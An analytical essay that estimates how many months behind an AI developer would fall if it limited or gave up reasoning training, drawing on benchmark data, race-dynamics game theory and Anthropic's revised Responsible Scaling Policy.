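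Growth in compute could also slow. Part of it has come from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4x a year according to Epoch AI. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, compute would grow by about 3.6x a year instead of 5x, and the 17-month delay would become 22 months.

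A cap on serial steps inside the network appears to carry a much smaller penalty. The published gain from looping layers, between 1.07x and 1.22x, corresponds to a delay of two to six weeks. That estimate is for a cap that only stops developers from looping. A cap that forced them to build shallower networks than they have now would carry a larger penalty, but there are no good figures for its size.

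### Adding progress in software

The formula so far treats compute as the only thing that improves models. Developers also find better methods and better data, so each year they need less compute to reach the same level. If this reduces the compute needed by a factor of a each year, then

years behind = ln(G) / ln(g × a)

The delay becomes shorter because the frontier was moving faster, so it passed the restricted developer's level more recently.

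Estimates of a, the rate of algorithmic progress, vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three earlier estimates of roughly 3x to 4x a year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute worried about advanced AI, estimates 16x to 60x for recent models and forecasts about 20x for the following year. With compute growing 5x a year, these rates give the following delays.

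| Yearly progress in software | Delay if a 10x gain is lost | Delay if a 3.2x gain is lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 9 months |
| 2x | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3x | 10 months | 5 months |
| 10x | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| 20x | 6 months | 3 months |
| 50x | 5 months | 2.5 months |

The faster rates probably make the delay look too short, because they include gains from reasoning models that a developer renouncing reasoning wouldn't get. Suppose reasoning produced a tenfold gain over two years, or about 3.2x a year. If software overall improved by 10x a year, everything else contributed the remaining 3.2x, and the delay from losing a tenfold gain would be 10 months instead of 7. In the online discussion of MIRI's post, its author also accepts that developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, which would inflate the measured rate.

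The gain from reasoning may also change with scale. In an experiment described in Epoch AI's newsletter, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older design, in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If reasoning training also works better at larger scales, the tenfold estimate, which comes from models of 2024 and early 2025, is too low for models of late 2026.

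The estimated penalty depends as much on the choice of tests as on any of these factors. In one comparison in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the gain was four times as large in mathematics as in science. A model that lost a factor of 10 in science would then lose a factor of 40 in mathematics. By the simple formula, it would be 17 months behind in science and more than two years behind in mathematics. It might not be behind at all in creative fiction.

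Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress sped up on four measures of ability. On three, it did when reasoning models arrived, with a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. Developers haven't trained models much for these conditions, which may explain the result, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier results and might have missed a change. A customer whose work resembles WeirdML more than a mathematics competition might hardly notice the delay if a developer accepted limits.

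### When the frontier had the same score

Readers can check these figures without a formula by choosing a model that does little or no long reasoning and finding when the best model available first reached its score on the same index. Epoch AI publishes the necessary scores and release dates for its Capabilities Index.

| Model | Released | Score | First model to reach that score | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
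| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | 137.6 | o1, December 17, 2024 | 2 months |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | July 25, 2025 | 139.0 | o1, December 17, 2024 | 7 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 25, 2025 | 144.8 | o3, April 16, 2025 | 3 months |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 5, 2026 | 143.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 31, 2025 | 13 months |

The two Qwen models make the fairest comparison. Alibaba released them on the same day in the same size, and trained one to think at length and the other to answer directly. This avoids a problem with some hybrid models, whose non-reasoning mode was neglected. The direct model was about four months further behind the frontier than the thinking one, which is less than the 9 months from the simple formula and close to the figure that allows for fast progress in software. But Alibaba may have used reasoning data to train both, so the gap may understate how far a ban on reasoning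 training would set a developer back.

The loss looks small when estimated from GPT-4.5, because OpenAI spent an unusual amount on pretraining it. But it looks large when estimated from GPT-5.5 Instant, because OpenAI built that model to be quick and presumably cheap, and may have sacrificed quality for reasons that have nothing to do with reasoning.

Epoch AI's trend lines suggest that the delay grows over time. At the end of February 2025, its trend for reasoning models was 8.3 points above its trend for other models. This was about 7 months of progress for reasoning models, which were improving by 14 points a year, while other models were improving by about 6. If both trends had continued to early December 2026, other models would have reached a score of about 147, which the reasoning trend passed about 19 months earlier, in May 2025.

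That extrapolation is probably too pessimistic. After February 2025 the leading developers put little effort into models that couldn't reason, and pretraining has since sped up sharply. The extrapolation still shows that a developer can't safely treat a ban on reasoning training as a one-time loss, because its rivals would keep improving the technique.

A cap that still allows some reasoning sets a developer back much less. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 at low effort when it came out on September 1, 2026. On the same version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 in June and Claude Opus 4.8 a 56. The frontier therefore passed 58 on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5, 12 weeks before Fable 5.1.

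These checks and the formula agree reasonably well. A cap at today's low effort settings would put a developer about three months behind, and losing nearly all long written reasoning would put it four to nine months behind. Giving up reasoning training as well would put it roughly 7 to 17 months behind, and possibly further behind each year. These estimates are averages over benchmarks that favour reasoning.

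### Making up the difference

A restricted developer would try to make up for the delay, and its options would depend on the limit. It could loop the model's layers if only written reasoning were capped, or have the model write longer chains of thought if only serial steps inside the network were capped. A ban on both would leave it with three main substitutes.

A developer that gives up reasoning could train a larger model instead. Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, and matching it without reasoning might take ten times as many, if the developer could find enough text. The larger model would also cost more to run, though how much this matters depends on the work. GPT-4.5 launched at $150 per million output tokens, when GPT-4o cost $10. A 500-token answer from GPT-4.5 cost 7.5 cents, the same as 7,000 tokens of thinking plus a 500-token answer at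 GPT-4o's price.

For short questions, a large model that answers at once can cost as little as a small one that thinks first, but long inputs make the large model much more expensive. GPT-4.5 charged $75 per million tokens read and GPT-4o charged $2.50, so a programmer who sent 20,000 tokens of code paid $1.50 for GPT-4.5 to read it and 5 cents for GPT-4o. For the programmers and agent users who spend the most, large models are therefore a poor substitute for small reasoning models.

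A developer could also run many attempts in parallel. This works well when a program can pick out a right answer, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment with a proof checker. But it can't replace a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before, because no single attempt gets far enough to finish it.

The third is search written by programmers, which works best on problems that can be described exactly, such as scheduling deliveries. Few customers have problems with such clear rules and goals.

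Substitutes therefore reduce the penalty most in mathematics, formal planning and testable code, where reasoning also produces its largest measured gains. They help much less with long, loosely specified office work. The real loss could be smaller than the benchmark figures for mathematics, planning and code, and close to them for office work.

Some customers would gain from a limit because they want speed. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the computing time for an average task on its index ranged from 1.5 minutes for Grok 4.3 to 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort. Even 1.5 minutes is too long for a caller waiting on the telephone. Longer projects take more time, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 at its three highest settings averaged between 26 and 36 minutes per task in a test of complex office work.

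GPT-5.5 Instant shows how little a delay can matter in such a market. It was 13 months behind the frontier at release by Epoch AI's index, yet a month later it was OpenAI's most-used model in ChatGPT. However, its users could also get a reasoned answer from OpenAI when they wanted one, which a developer under a limit couldn't offer.

### Acting alone or together

A developer can lose its rank through a delay of a few months. If only Anthropic had been capped at low effort, Fable 5.1 would have scored 58, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, both at 61. Anthropic would have fallen from first to third at best among the companies on the index.

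If every developer had accepted the limit, the order might not have changed much, or Anthropic might have moved up. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning tied for second place behind Gemini 3 Pro. With reasoning turned off, it ranked first among non-reasoning models, with 60 points to 55 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max (Artificial Analysis, 2025). That comparison leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because customers couldn't turn off its reasoning, so nobody knows how it would have scored.

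The same difference appears in profits. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on the models of two identical developers. Long reasoning costs each developer $10 million a year to provide, and limited reasoning costs $6 million. If both accept a limit, customers spend only $90 million, because the models are worse. If one developer accepts it alone, customers still spend $100 million, but only $30 million goes to that developer. The table shows one developer's profit in millions of dollars.

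| | Rival uses long reasoning | Rival accepts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses long reasoning | 40 | 60 |
| Developer accepts the limit | 24 | 39 |

A developer that accepts the limit alone loses $16 million, or 40% of its profit. If both accept it, they lose $2 million between them, or 2.5% of their combined profit. Each developer earns more with long reasoning whatever the other does, so both will adopt it as quickly as they can.

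The unilateral penalty depends on how many customers leave a lone developer that holds back, while the shared penalty depends mainly on how much less everyone spends when all the models are limited. In this example, both developers would rush into long reasoning as long as a lone holdout kept less than 46% of the spending, whether a joint limit shrank the market by a tenth or by half. Rapid adoption is therefore good evidence that developers feared losing customers to each other, but very weak evidence of the size of the shared penalty.

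*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a harsher version of this problem in which only one team can win. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

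Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the extra risk in those cases costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

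In the two-team case, racing gives each team an expected payoff of 0.25, because it wins half the time and half of those wins succeed. If both teams chose full safety, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would double to 0.5. If only one team chose full safety, it would win only when its capability exceeded its rival's by more than 0.5, which happens one time in eight, so its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.125.

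Here the shared penalty for caution is negative, and the unilateral penalty is severe. The same two teams would choose full safety if enmity were lower, at e = 0.5. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once both teams know each other's capabilities, which is worrying for an industry that publishes its benchmark scores. When capabilities are public, the leading team also chooses its level of safety according to its lead, so a developer well ahead of its rivals can be more cautious than one in a close race.

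The model's unilateral penalty is too large for the present market, where a company in third place still has customers. The model fits better if developers believe that the first AI able to take over AI research will put its owner permanently ahead. It also assumes that precautions work, so a limit on reasoning would count as one only if it made AI systems safer.

AI safety researchers often use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money or time needed to build a safe system instead of an equally capable one without precautions. The tax can also take the form of lower performance. If a ban on reasoning training raised the cost of training the same model from $100 million to $1 billion, the tax would be $900 million. A developer that kept to its old budget would instead be delayed by 17 months, according to the simple formula. The tax is the same whether or not rivals accept the limit, but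 it takes customers away from a developer only when its rivals have not accepted the limit.

A joint limit would also have to cover nearly everyone who could catch up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. If the leading companies accepted a limit that delayed them by nine months and developers of downloadable models did not, the leading companies might lose their lead. A three-month delay would probably leave them ahead.

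### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment because of what Anthropic might lose by acting alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

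Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak grounds for asking others to act. The main example was biology, where models passed the quick tests and a long laboratory trial still gave ambiguous results. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which said that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

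Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the company's main justification for changing its policy as a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund report a second argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

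Anthropic's new policy keeps the safeguards it introduced in May 2025, whatever competitors do. These strengthened protection against the theft of its models and their use to make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic said it had managed this alone at reasonable cost. The policy makes stronger safeguards depend on whether other companies adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead, which resembles how the leading team behaves in the race model. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was similar.

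This is fairly good evidence that a developer will accept a modest penalty when acting alone but refuse a large one. It is weaker evidence of how large either penalty is. Anthropic has an interest in describing restraint as futile, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think the company simply broke its word. The earlier promise was also less firm than it sounded, because from its second version the policy allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

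A pause is also a much heavier burden than most limits on reasoning. A developer that pauses keeps falling behind until it resumes, so a one-year pause leaves it about a year behind, whereas a developer that caps its models at low effort might stay about three months behind. By that comparison, such a cap is closer to the safeguards Anthropic kept than to the pause commitment it dropped. Anthropic dropped that commitment before reaching the levels that worried it most, so there is no record of how many customers it would have lost by keeping it.
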